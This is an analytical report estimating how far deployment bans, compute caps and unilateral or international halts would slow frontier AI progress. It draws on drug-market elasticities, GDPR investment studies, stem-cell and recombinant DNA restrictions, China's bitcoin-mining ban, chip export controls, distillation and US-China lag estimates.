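The interruptions of 2026 were too brief to show how a lasting loss of customers would affect AI research, but economists have measured comparable effects in older industries. Studies of drug companies provide evidence on how research responds to a smaller expected market, and studies of European start-ups provide evidence on how investors respond to rules about use. The closest comparisons for restrictions on research itself are the restrictions on American stem-cell research and early genetic engineering.

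### What a smaller market does to drug research

It is hard to measure how market size affects research because a good new drug also creates its own market. Economists therefore look for changes in demand that research did not cause. In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) used one such change, the ageing of the American baby-boom generation. They sorted drugs into 33 categories, estimated how much each age group spends on each category, and calculated how each category's potential market changed between 1970 and 2000. They then compared new drug approvals in categories whose potential markets grew faster with approvals in categories whose markets grew more slowly or shrank.

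When the potential market was 1% larger, about 3.5% more drugs with a new active ingredient reached the American market (95% interval: roughly 1.2% to 5.9%). Economists call this percentage response an elasticity.

The elasticity of 3.5 looks implausibly high because it is measured against the potential market, which reflects only changes in population and income and assumes that people of a given age keep the same habits. Acemoglu and Linn found that actual drug use rose by about 4% for each 1% increase in the potential market. Dividing 3.5 by 4 gives an elasticity of about 0.9 with respect to the actual market. This estimate is rough because both numbers have wide margins of error.

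Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015) found a much lower elasticity, 0.23, in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*. They used drug sales in 14 countries from 1997 to 2007 and compared classes of drugs over time. To isolate demand, they predicted sales from population, national income and deaths from the relevant diseases.

In the 2014 version of the paper, Dubois and colleagues report elasticities from 0.03 to 0.32, depending on the statistical model. One model that assumes the same elasticity for every class of drug gives 0.10, with an interval of about 0.075 to 0.145. The figure of 0.23 is the average when the elasticity can differ between classes. That average implies that companies need about $2.5 billion in additional lifetime revenue to develop one more drug, which is plausible given what drugs cost to develop and sell.

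Dubois and colleagues object that an elasticity near four would mean new drugs get cheaper to find as companies find more of them. The objection is fair for an elasticity based on actual sales, but Acemoglu and Linn base theirs on the potential market. After the conversion, the two studies differ by a factor of about four rather than more than fifteen.

Most of the earlier estimates that Dubois and colleagues review are near 0.5. Two are much higher, at 2.75 for new vaccines and 2.8 for early clinical trials after the American government began subsidising drugs for the elderly. The figure for trials may overstate the effect on finished drugs, because many trials fail.

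There are good reasons to expect an elasticity below one. As a market grows, more companies enter and push prices down, some of them duplicate each other's research, and the easiest discoveries get used up. When a market shrinks, companies presumably drop their least promising projects first, so their discoveries fall by a smaller percentage than the market does.

If a deployment restriction makes a market 20% smaller and the elasticity is ε, the number of new products falls to 0.8^ε of its former level. The last column of the table assumes that frontier progress slows in the same proportion.

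| Elasticity | Basis | Fall in new products | Delay for each year under the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Dubois and colleagues, same elasticity for all classes | 2% | 0.3 months |
| 0.23 | Dubois and colleagues, average across classes | 5% | 0.6 months |
| 0.5 | Typical earlier estimate | 11% | 1.3 months |
| 0.87 | Acemoglu and Linn, converted to the actual market | 18% | 2.1 months |

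Losing a fifth of the market therefore delays progress by about a week to two months for each year the restriction lasts. The disagreement between the studies matters more for severe restrictions. If the market shrank by 90%, new products would fall by 41% at an elasticity of 0.23 and by 87% at 0.87. Neither study covers a loss that large, so both percentages are extrapolations.

### Moving research to other products

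The drug studies may overstate how much total research falls, because they mostly compare one category of drug with another. If a company stops working on heart disease and hires cancer researchers instead, the gap between the two categories widens even though the company's research budget stays the same.

Acemoglu and Linn also estimated the effect without controlling for changes common to all categories, and the elasticity for new active ingredients fell from 3.54 to 0.41. They warn that other things changed over those thirty years, but the drop is consistent with the total amount of research responding much less than its distribution across categories.

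This distinction matters for sector bans. If banks could no longer use AI to decide on loans, developers would stop building tools for that purpose and look for customers elsewhere. Most frontier research is not specific to one industry, since a model that reasons better is more useful to banks, hospitals and engineers. A sector ban should therefore reduce product development for that sector much more than it slows frontier progress.

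The timing of drug research also shows that companies act on forecasts. A drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from the laboratory to approval, and Acemoglu and Linn conclude that research responds to market changes 10 to 20 years before they happen. But their theory implies that companies don't want to develop a drug too early, because a rival could have a better one by the time the market grows.

The same reasoning could apply to a release ban with a fixed end date. Developers would have little commercial reason to finish a product early in the ban and a strong reason to have their best model ready on the day it ended. But they would still want better models for internal use throughout.

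### How investors reacted to European privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets conditions on how companies collect and use personal data. Like a sector ban, it applies where the users are. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) estimates the regulation's effect on venture capital by comparing the change in European deals with the change in American ones between January 2014 and April 2019. According to the publisher's summary, INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States. The fall was about 31% for companies that rely heavily on data and 30.3% for companies up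 to three years old.

A relative fall can exaggerate the worldwide loss. Suppose Europe and America each had 100 deals a month, and investors moved 15 of them from Europe to America. Europe would have 85 and America 115, a relative fall of 26%, but the total would not change. Comparing Europe with the rest of the world instead of America gives similar results, which makes it less likely that investors simply moved their money across the Atlantic. They could still have moved some of it abroad, which would matter for AI because a developer abroad might receive the money that a restricted one lost.

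The follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), separates American from European investors and extends the data to the end of 2019. Relative to deals in American companies, the number of European deals led by American investors fell by 20.6% and the amount invested in them by 13.2%. For deals led by European investors, the falls were 13.0% and 4.5%, and neither was statistically significant. The evidence of a pullback is therefore stronger for American investors than for European ones.

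Some American investors stayed in Europe but let a local investor take the lead. Deals with both American and European investors became about 37% more likely. Foreign investors in a restricted AI company might also look for a local partner who understands the new rules.

Something else that changed in Europe in 2018 might explain the results of both studies. A revised version of the follow-up by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) addresses this by also comparing industries that use a lot of personal data with those that use little. Anything that affected all European start-ups equally, such as a weak economy, then cancels out. In the data-heavy industries, funding rounds with American but no European investors fell by a relative 19.2%. That supports the finding about foreign investors but does not show that total investment fell by as much.

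Investors had two years' notice of the GDPR, but Jia, Jin and Wagman found that it affected investment much less before enforcement began than after. INFORMS reports that the effects were larger in the first six months of enforcement than later. Uncertainty may explain both findings, because many start-ups depend on large platforms such as Google and Facebook, which explained how they would comply only around when enforcement began. An emergency AI law passed within weeks of a disaster could be even less clear, so investment might fall sharply at first and partly recover once companies learned what the law required.

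### The dispute over disappearing apps

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) report larger effects on products. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%. The study has no good comparison group, because the law covers any company that handles the data of people in the EU.

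In *Response*, Kollnig and Binns (2022) attribute most of the disappearances to Google's removal of outdated apps, which began in 2018. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to work with recent versions of Android. Almost 117,000 apps disappeared on a single day in March 2018, about two months before enforcement of the GDPR began. The GDPR also covered Apple's store, where the number of apps barely changed that spring.

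The sudden drop in March is good evidence for this explanation, since thousands of separate developers are unlikely to have left on the same day. The comparison with Apple is less convincing because Apple charges developers $99 a year, so they had probably already withdrawn many of the neglected apps that the GDPR might otherwise have driven out.

The law probably did have some effect. In Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had gone out of business, but its results still suggest a smaller effect than the loss of a third of all apps.

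The study also found that the number of new apps that became popular fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so fewer attempts lead to fewer successes. Frontier AI research also depends on many uncertain attempts, but most of them are internal experiments. A release licence could therefore greatly reduce the number of AI products without reducing those experiments.

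### Restrictions on research itself

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the effect by counting later papers that cited key discoveries in the field. It compared citations by American and foreign authors before and after the change, and used citations to other biological research to account for general trends.

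American output was 35% to 40% below the expected level. The shortfall came mostly between 2001 and 2003, then shrank even though the funding limits stayed in place until 2009. Researchers at elite American universities and those who worked with foreign partners led the recovery. The elite universities probably found it easier to raise private money, and the American limits didn't apply to the foreign partners' laboratories.

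If output was 35% to 40% below its expected level for two years, American researchers lost the equivalent of eight to ten months' work. Worldwide progress probably slowed less, because foreign laboratories continued working. Some of the measured shortfall may reflect faster work abroad, since foreign authors were part of the comparison group.

The pause on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, was shorter but stricter. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including ones that might spread antibiotic resistance or that involved tumour-causing viruses. In February 1975, scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed that most of this work could resume with safety precautions.

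The pause lasted about seven months, but the US National Institutes of Health took another sixteen to issue detailed rules. Genentech, founded in 1976, and its academic partners nevertheless produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978. They built the insulin gene chemically instead of copying it from human cells, which let them work under lighter restrictions. A compute cap might likewise push AI researchers towards methods it restricts less.

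Nobody can say how much earlier insulin would have arrived without the pause, because scientists around the world followed it, leaving no comparison group. The pause was also easier to organise than an AI moratorium would be, because the field was small, many of its leaders supported the pause, and no company yet depended on selling the results.

### Size, speed and persistence

| Case | What changed | Size of effect | Onset | Persistence |
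|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug research | Expected sales | 2% to 18% fewer new drugs if the market is 20% smaller | Ten years or more for finished drugs | Probably as long as the market stays small |
| Venture capital under the GDPR | Rules on using personal data | 26% fewer EU deals relative to the US | Mostly after enforcement began | Weaker after six months; unknown after 2019 |
| Apps under the GDPR | The same rules | Up to 47% fewer new apps; cause disputed | Around the start of enforcement | Unknown after 2019 |
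| Stem cells | Federal research funding | US output 35% to 40% below expectations | Within two years | Mostly before 2004, though the limits lasted until 2009 |
| Recombinant DNA | Permission among scientists to do certain experiments | Those experiments stopped; later delay unknown | Immediate | Seven months, then safety rules |

The two restrictions on research affected it sooner than a smaller market would have, because they interrupted work already under way. Lost sales or investment affect research only after a company changes its plans. The stem-cell effect was also larger than most of the others, but the table can't show that restricting research always has a larger effect, because the policies also differed in how they affected money. The GDPR made products more expensive to run, while the stem-cell policy removed a major source of funding.

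The stem-cell case also shows that researchers can adapt while a restriction remains in force. Projecting the shortfall of the first two years to 2009 would have greatly overestimated the delay. Forecasters could make a similar mistake with AI if a compute cap slows progress most at first and developers then find methods that need less compute.

### How AI differs

Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI models, so lost sales probably slow progress less than in the drug industry. These companies duplicate much of each other's work, so the frontier can keep advancing if one strong company continues while others cut back. But having so few companies probably increases the effect of training restrictions, because inspectors can watch a few developers much more closely than they could watch every biology laboratory.

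A deployment restriction could reduce research by more than an estimate based on current sales would indicate, because the drug elasticities apply to the expected market, which could shrink by more than current sales. If a rule removed 20% of sales but convinced investors that the future market would be 40% smaller, research output would fall by 11% at an elasticity of 0.23, compared with 5% if they expected the market to shrink by only 20%. At an elasticity of 0.87, it would fall by 36% instead of 18%. If investors expected the restriction to end soon, the effect could be smaller than the estimate based on current sales.

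Governments' strategic interest in AI probably makes both kinds of restriction less effective. A government that bans public release can still buy services for its armed forces or pay for research. It might also exempt military projects from a training cap. Stem-cell researchers received similar public support in 2004, when California's voters approved $3 billion for the field despite the federal limits. How far public money could replace lost AI sales is uncertain, because frontier developers now spend far more than $3 billion.

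A temporary release ban would take a larger share of a product's sales in AI than in drugs, because AI models are replaced sooner. Dubois and colleagues assume that a typical drug earns money for about twenty years. If its sales were the same every year and the company discounted later ones at about 5% a year, losing the first year would cost about 8% of their total value. A one-year ban would eliminate all sales of an AI model that is replaced by a better one after a year. The loss to research is smaller, because the developer can use what it learned to build the next model. Developers can also change their research plans within months.

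Two years of reduced research would also span several generations of AI models but only part of the development of one drug. The delay in reaching a given level of capability would not necessarily be longer in months, but a government would see the effect of a training restriction much sooner.

Compute is harder to replace than research money. American stem-cell scientists who lost federal funding could look for private donors, but a developer under a legal cap can't use more compute however much money it has. In this respect, the stem-cell study probably understates how much a strict training restriction would slow progress, at least until better methods make up for the missing compute.

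The drug industry also has no equivalent of the chips that a release ban frees. Refusing to approve a drug doesn't give its maker more laboratories, and the maker can't use the drug to discover the next one. For a broad release ban, the freed chips and the internal use of unreleased models probably outweigh the loss of expected sales in the first year or two, so the drug elasticities are a better guide to the years after that.

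## Relocation and catch-up by other countries

American limits on stem-cell funding did not apply in foreign laboratories, which helped researchers with partners abroad recover. A national restriction on AI could similarly become less effective if developers moved their research abroad. Even if they stayed, their staff, investors or customers could go to foreign companies. A foreign rival could also catch up without anyone moving.

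### What a rule is tied to

A developer can't escape a sector ban by moving abroad, because the ban applies where the customer is. Lawmakers have to tie a restriction on training to something else, such as the data centre's location, the developer's nationality or the chips.

| Rule tied to | Example | Does moving the laboratory help? | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's location | Sector ban | No | Customers secretly use foreign services |
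| Data centre's location | Compute cap on American sites | Yes | Renting chips abroad |
| Developer's nationality | Compute cap on American companies worldwide | Only if the company itself becomes foreign | Staff and investors start a foreign company |
| Chips | Export licence with conditions on use | Not while the government controls the supply | Smuggling, or chips made elsewhere |

A government can combine these. The Fable directive, for example, barred foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using two models. A compute cap that covered American companies, their foreign subsidiaries and the chips they export would be much harder to escape than one that covered only data centres in the United States.

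### How bitcoin miners responded to China's ban

China's ban on bitcoin mining in June 2021 is a well-documented case of computing capacity leaving a country. Miners earn bitcoins by running specialised machines that compete to solve numerical puzzles. The machines' combined computing power is called the hashrate. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimate each country's share of the hashrate from location data supplied by mining pools, which are groups of miners who split their earnings.

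*Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that the global hashrate fell by 38% in June 2021, roughly China's entire share, which suggests that Chinese miners switched off their machines at about the same time. By late December it was almost back to its level before the ban, according to *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022), and in February 2022 it set a record. If capacity fell by 38% and recovered steadily over six months, the network lost a little more than one month's worth of computing.

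| Share of global hashrate | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% reported | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

Much of the Chinese capacity never left, or soon came back. China's reported share jumped from zero in August to 22% in September, too fast for miners to have built new hidden sites. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks many had kept working and used foreign proxy servers to hide their location. Others used off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites. By January the network was close to its old size and China's share was about half what it had been in April 2021, so roughly half the Chinese capacity was running despite the ban.

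The ban explains only part of the growth in Bitcoin mining elsewhere. China's share had already fallen from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Bitcoin Mining Dominance Was Slipping Before the Crackdown Started*. Kazakhstan, an early destination for miners, later lost some of them after power cuts, an internet shutdown and higher taxes.

### What an AI developer could move

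Bitcoin miners can move quickly because each machine works on its own and needs little more than electricity and an ordinary internet connection. A large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data over a very fast network. Chan testified to Congress that American data centres are reaching gigawatt scale, with hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Large data centres usually take more than a year to build, so a frontier developer could hardly recover in six months as the miners did. It couldn't hide a gigawatt site, though it might hide a smaller one used for experiments.

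However, a developer can rent chips abroad while its staff stay at home. Chinese companies have done this for years. The White House says that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, trained its Kimi K3 model on banned American chips in Thailand, according to a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. An American developer could do the same under a cap that applied only within the United States.

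An American developer that moved its training abroad would probably find too few chips. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. The capacity that Chinese laboratories rent abroad is therefore less than a sixteenth of what the American ones have. Other countries have more chips than that, but existing customers use many of them. Over several years, American developers could have new data centres built abroad, unless the US government blocked the export of the chips.

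Researchers could move faster than data centres, but few have moved to China so far. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much and have fewer chips for experiments. But these figures come from a period without American limits on training. A long moratorium would remove one of the main reasons to stay, and researchers could also go to Britain, Canada or the Gulf states.

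Customers could switch to foreign models within days if a deployment ban left those models available. *La IA china acorta distancias*, a Bloomberg Businessweek article published by El Financiero (2026), reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase already use Chinese models. But Chinese developers would gain less revenue than American ones lost. Polsia, a start-up in San Francisco, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving to a Chinese model. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. If all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers switched and saved as much as Polsia did, the Chinese companies' revenue would only double. The increase might be even smaller, because many of their models are free to download.

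### Products withheld from Europe

Companies that object to European rules have often held back products without moving their research. Google opened its chatbot Bard to American and British users in March 2023 but to EU users only in July, after questions from Ireland's privacy regulator. Meta launched its social network Threads in the United States in July 2023 and in the EU in December. Apple released its AI features on American iPhones in October 2024 but, citing uncertainty over EU competition law, waited about five months to release them on European ones. In 2024, Meta also refused to license its image-reading Llama models to companies based in the EU.

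Meta and Google kept their AI laboratories in Paris while delaying launches in Europe. Closing the laboratories wouldn't have exempted any product from European rules, and the companies could develop models in Europe that they did not sell there. The delays affected European users but had no visible effect on frontier progress. An American restriction would be harder to avoid this way, because American developers can't give up their home market as easily as they can postpone a European launch.

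### Export controls as a compute limit on a rival

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These restrictions are the closest thing to a long-running compute cap on frontier developers, although they limit the developers' supply of chips rather than the size of their training runs.

The controls have made compute more expensive for Chinese companies but have not cut off their access to it. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that these companies pay about 60% more for compute than they would without the controls. It also cites reports that they spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that controls affect a whole AI industry more than any single training run. A company with too few chips can still gather enough to train one flagship model, but it then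 has fewer left for running experiments and serving customers.

Enforcement has been uneven. Lohn (2026) testified to Congress that Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips. The American government also weakened its limits. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the H200, the chip at the centre of the policy.

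On 16 November the department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, the developer Zhipu has postponed releases because it has less access to such chips, while data centres in the region now have spare capacity. If the reports are right, closing a route to rented chips can delay releases within weeks, much sooner than the loss of a new data centre would.

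### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Most other estimates are similar. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

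Estimates of how far Chinese models lag can vary considerably with the benchmark. On one index that keeps the same tests over time, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a Claude model released 64 days earlier, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of work by the engineer Sebastian Raschka. On a newer index with added tests, the same model scored 47 against 65 for the best Claude model, and Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months.

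Comparing release dates also understates the American lead, because American companies often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead for this reason.

### How much depends on copying

Chinese developers have kept up despite having far fewer chips, partly by training on the outputs of American models (distillation). Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Anthropic had found three Chinese companies using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges. By September, Anthropic had reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

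Training a model on another model's outputs works well in small tests. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Developers at the frontier need far more data, but the American company generates it on its own chips. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that once one Chinese developer succeeds, others can copy from it.

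The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes about six and a half months of that gap. A simple calculation also gives a lead of about 13 months. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, effective training compute grows about 13-fold a year, so a developer with a sixteenth of the compute is about 1.1 years behind (ln(16)/ln(13)).

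That calculation is sensitive to the compute ratio, and estimates of that ratio differ. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought, Parrack (2026) puts the national ratio at nine to one, while the AI Futures Project uses five to one.

| American advantage in compute | Lead from compute alone |
|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | 13 months |
| 9 to 1 | 10 months |
| 5 to 1 | 7.5 months |

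If the ratio is only five to one, compute alone explains the lag that Epoch AI measured, and copying outputs may matter little. But the formula assumes that both countries use equally good methods. Chinese developers learn many of their methods from American research, so without that research they would probably be further behind than the table shows.

Efficiency gains in China are unlikely to make up for having less compute. DeepSeek has produced important innovations, but American developers can adopt them too and have more chips for their own experiments. Epoch AI doubts that borrowed ideas can offset a tenfold difference in compute. Even a company that understood a rival's method immediately would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the rival kept improving.

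American companies are now trying to prevent copying. Anthropic hides its models' full reasoning and says early evidence shows its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. The company has a commercial interest in showing success and in lobbying for stricter rules on Chinese rivals. It also expects attackers to find ways around the measures. Resellers already offer Chinese customers access to Claude through foreign proxies. When a model writes code, its actions, such as editing files and running tests, also stay visible, and ChinaTalk notes that Chinese developers can train on those without seeing its reasoning.

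### How long an American halt would hold back the frontier

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. These figures are compatible because they measure different things. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes between how long ago the leader was where the follower is now and how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. The second period is longer if the follower slows down once it has no new models to copy.

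Chinese developers would have to advance at a third to two thirds of the normal American pace to cover four to eight months of American progress in twelve months. That seems plausible for companies with much less compute and no leader to follow, but the AI Futures Project offers the estimate as a judgment and gives no calculation.

Suppose China is six months behind and advances at half the normal pace without American models to learn from. The table shows how late the world's most capable model would be, ignoring any rebound.

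| Policy | Delay after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US halts and restarts when China draws level | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| US stays halted; China reaches the normal pace once ahead | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| US stays halted; China continues at half the normal pace | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
| US advances at half its normal pace | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
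| Both countries halt | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |

A unilateral American halt would therefore delay the world frontier by about a year at most, unless China also slowed down or remained slow after taking the lead. The scenario in the third row would require an American government to watch China pull ahead for two years without responding. The AI Futures Project expects that the United States would speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, and thinks domestic limits can gain "at most a year or so".

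Slowing down could produce a longer delay than stopping. In the fourth row, the United States advances as fast as China can on its own, so China never catches up and the restriction can stay in place. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart and could do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could then slow down by almost half and still match the Chinese pace. This margin would shrink if China pooled its companies' chips or if export controls failed, and it would be smaller from the start if Chinese developers could keep copying.

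An American release ban would affect China differently. If American developers held back each model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to copy older ones, so ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay the same or widen. The public frontier would stand still until Chinese developers matched the last American release, and would then advance with Chinese releases. This assumes that the ban covered foreign customers, since Chinese developers could still copy new models that American companies sold abroad.

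### Whether a slowdown gives up the lead

Critics of unilateral limits argue that the US lead over China is too short to give up. Sacks says every month counts. Amodei, who supports slowing down, accepts that democracies can do so only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. On this view, even a successful twelve-month delay would let China catch up.

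The usual reply is that the American lead is less valuable than it looks while China can steal or copy American models. The AI Futures Project argues that a race to superhuman AI could give China the same capabilities shortly after American companies reached them, because those companies are far from secure against a nation state. Slowing down to improve security could give them a larger lead at the most important capability levels. Parrack agrees and adds that the United States would keep its advantage in chips, which China can't copy along with a model.

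This reply is stronger for a slowdown than for a complete halt. A halt gives companies time to improve security, but it also gives China time to catch up, and the best existing models are still worth stealing during the halt. The reply also holds only if companies use the time to improve security. Better security would help even without a slowdown, so the case for slowing down depends on companies being unable to secure their models quickly enough at full speed.

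When Qian asked people in Washington how large an American lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. If officials always want a larger lead before they accept limits, an American restriction may be short or never start, however much it could delay frontier progress. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the more useful measure is what the gap would become if the United States slowed down.

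### What an international agreement changes

If China and the United States both stopped, neither could gain on the other, and the pause would last as long as their agreement held. The AI Futures Project thinks an agreement could delay progress by years and potentially decades. It would also take longer to arrange, and El Financiero reports that neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seems willing to slow down.

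A sector ban does not need an international agreement to work, because each government can enforce it on its own market. A training cap does need one, and each country would have to know that the others were complying. Domestic auditors can interview a company's staff and read its records. Foreign inspectors would have less reason to trust the staff or the records, since a government might help its own companies cheat.

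*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking chips from the factory onwards in a global register, checking who buys them, and building limits on training into the hardware. Inspectors would compare the register with what they found in data centres. Some of the hardware this requires is not ready. The AI Futures Project suggests fitting data centres with devices that monitor network traffic and converting the centres so that they can only run finished models. Without such preparation, it says, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time.

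The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends that the American government build one fully verifiable data centre as a demonstration and fund research on verification. It also recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor another country's compute without its help, which would be useful if negotiations failed.

Hidden chips are the hardest problem. About 8,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform 10^26 operations in a year. That is less than 1% of the number of chips the Commerce Department had approved for China by May. Inspectors could easily find a gigawatt data centre, but a site with 8,000 chips needs only about a hundredth as much power, and the bitcoin miners showed how much computing can continue secretly at small sites. A hidden project of this size would probably not overtake a frontier that had stopped well above 10^26 operations,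 at least not soon. But if methods improved threefold a year, the same work would need only about 2,700 chips after one year and 900 after two, so inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites to keep the agreement effective.
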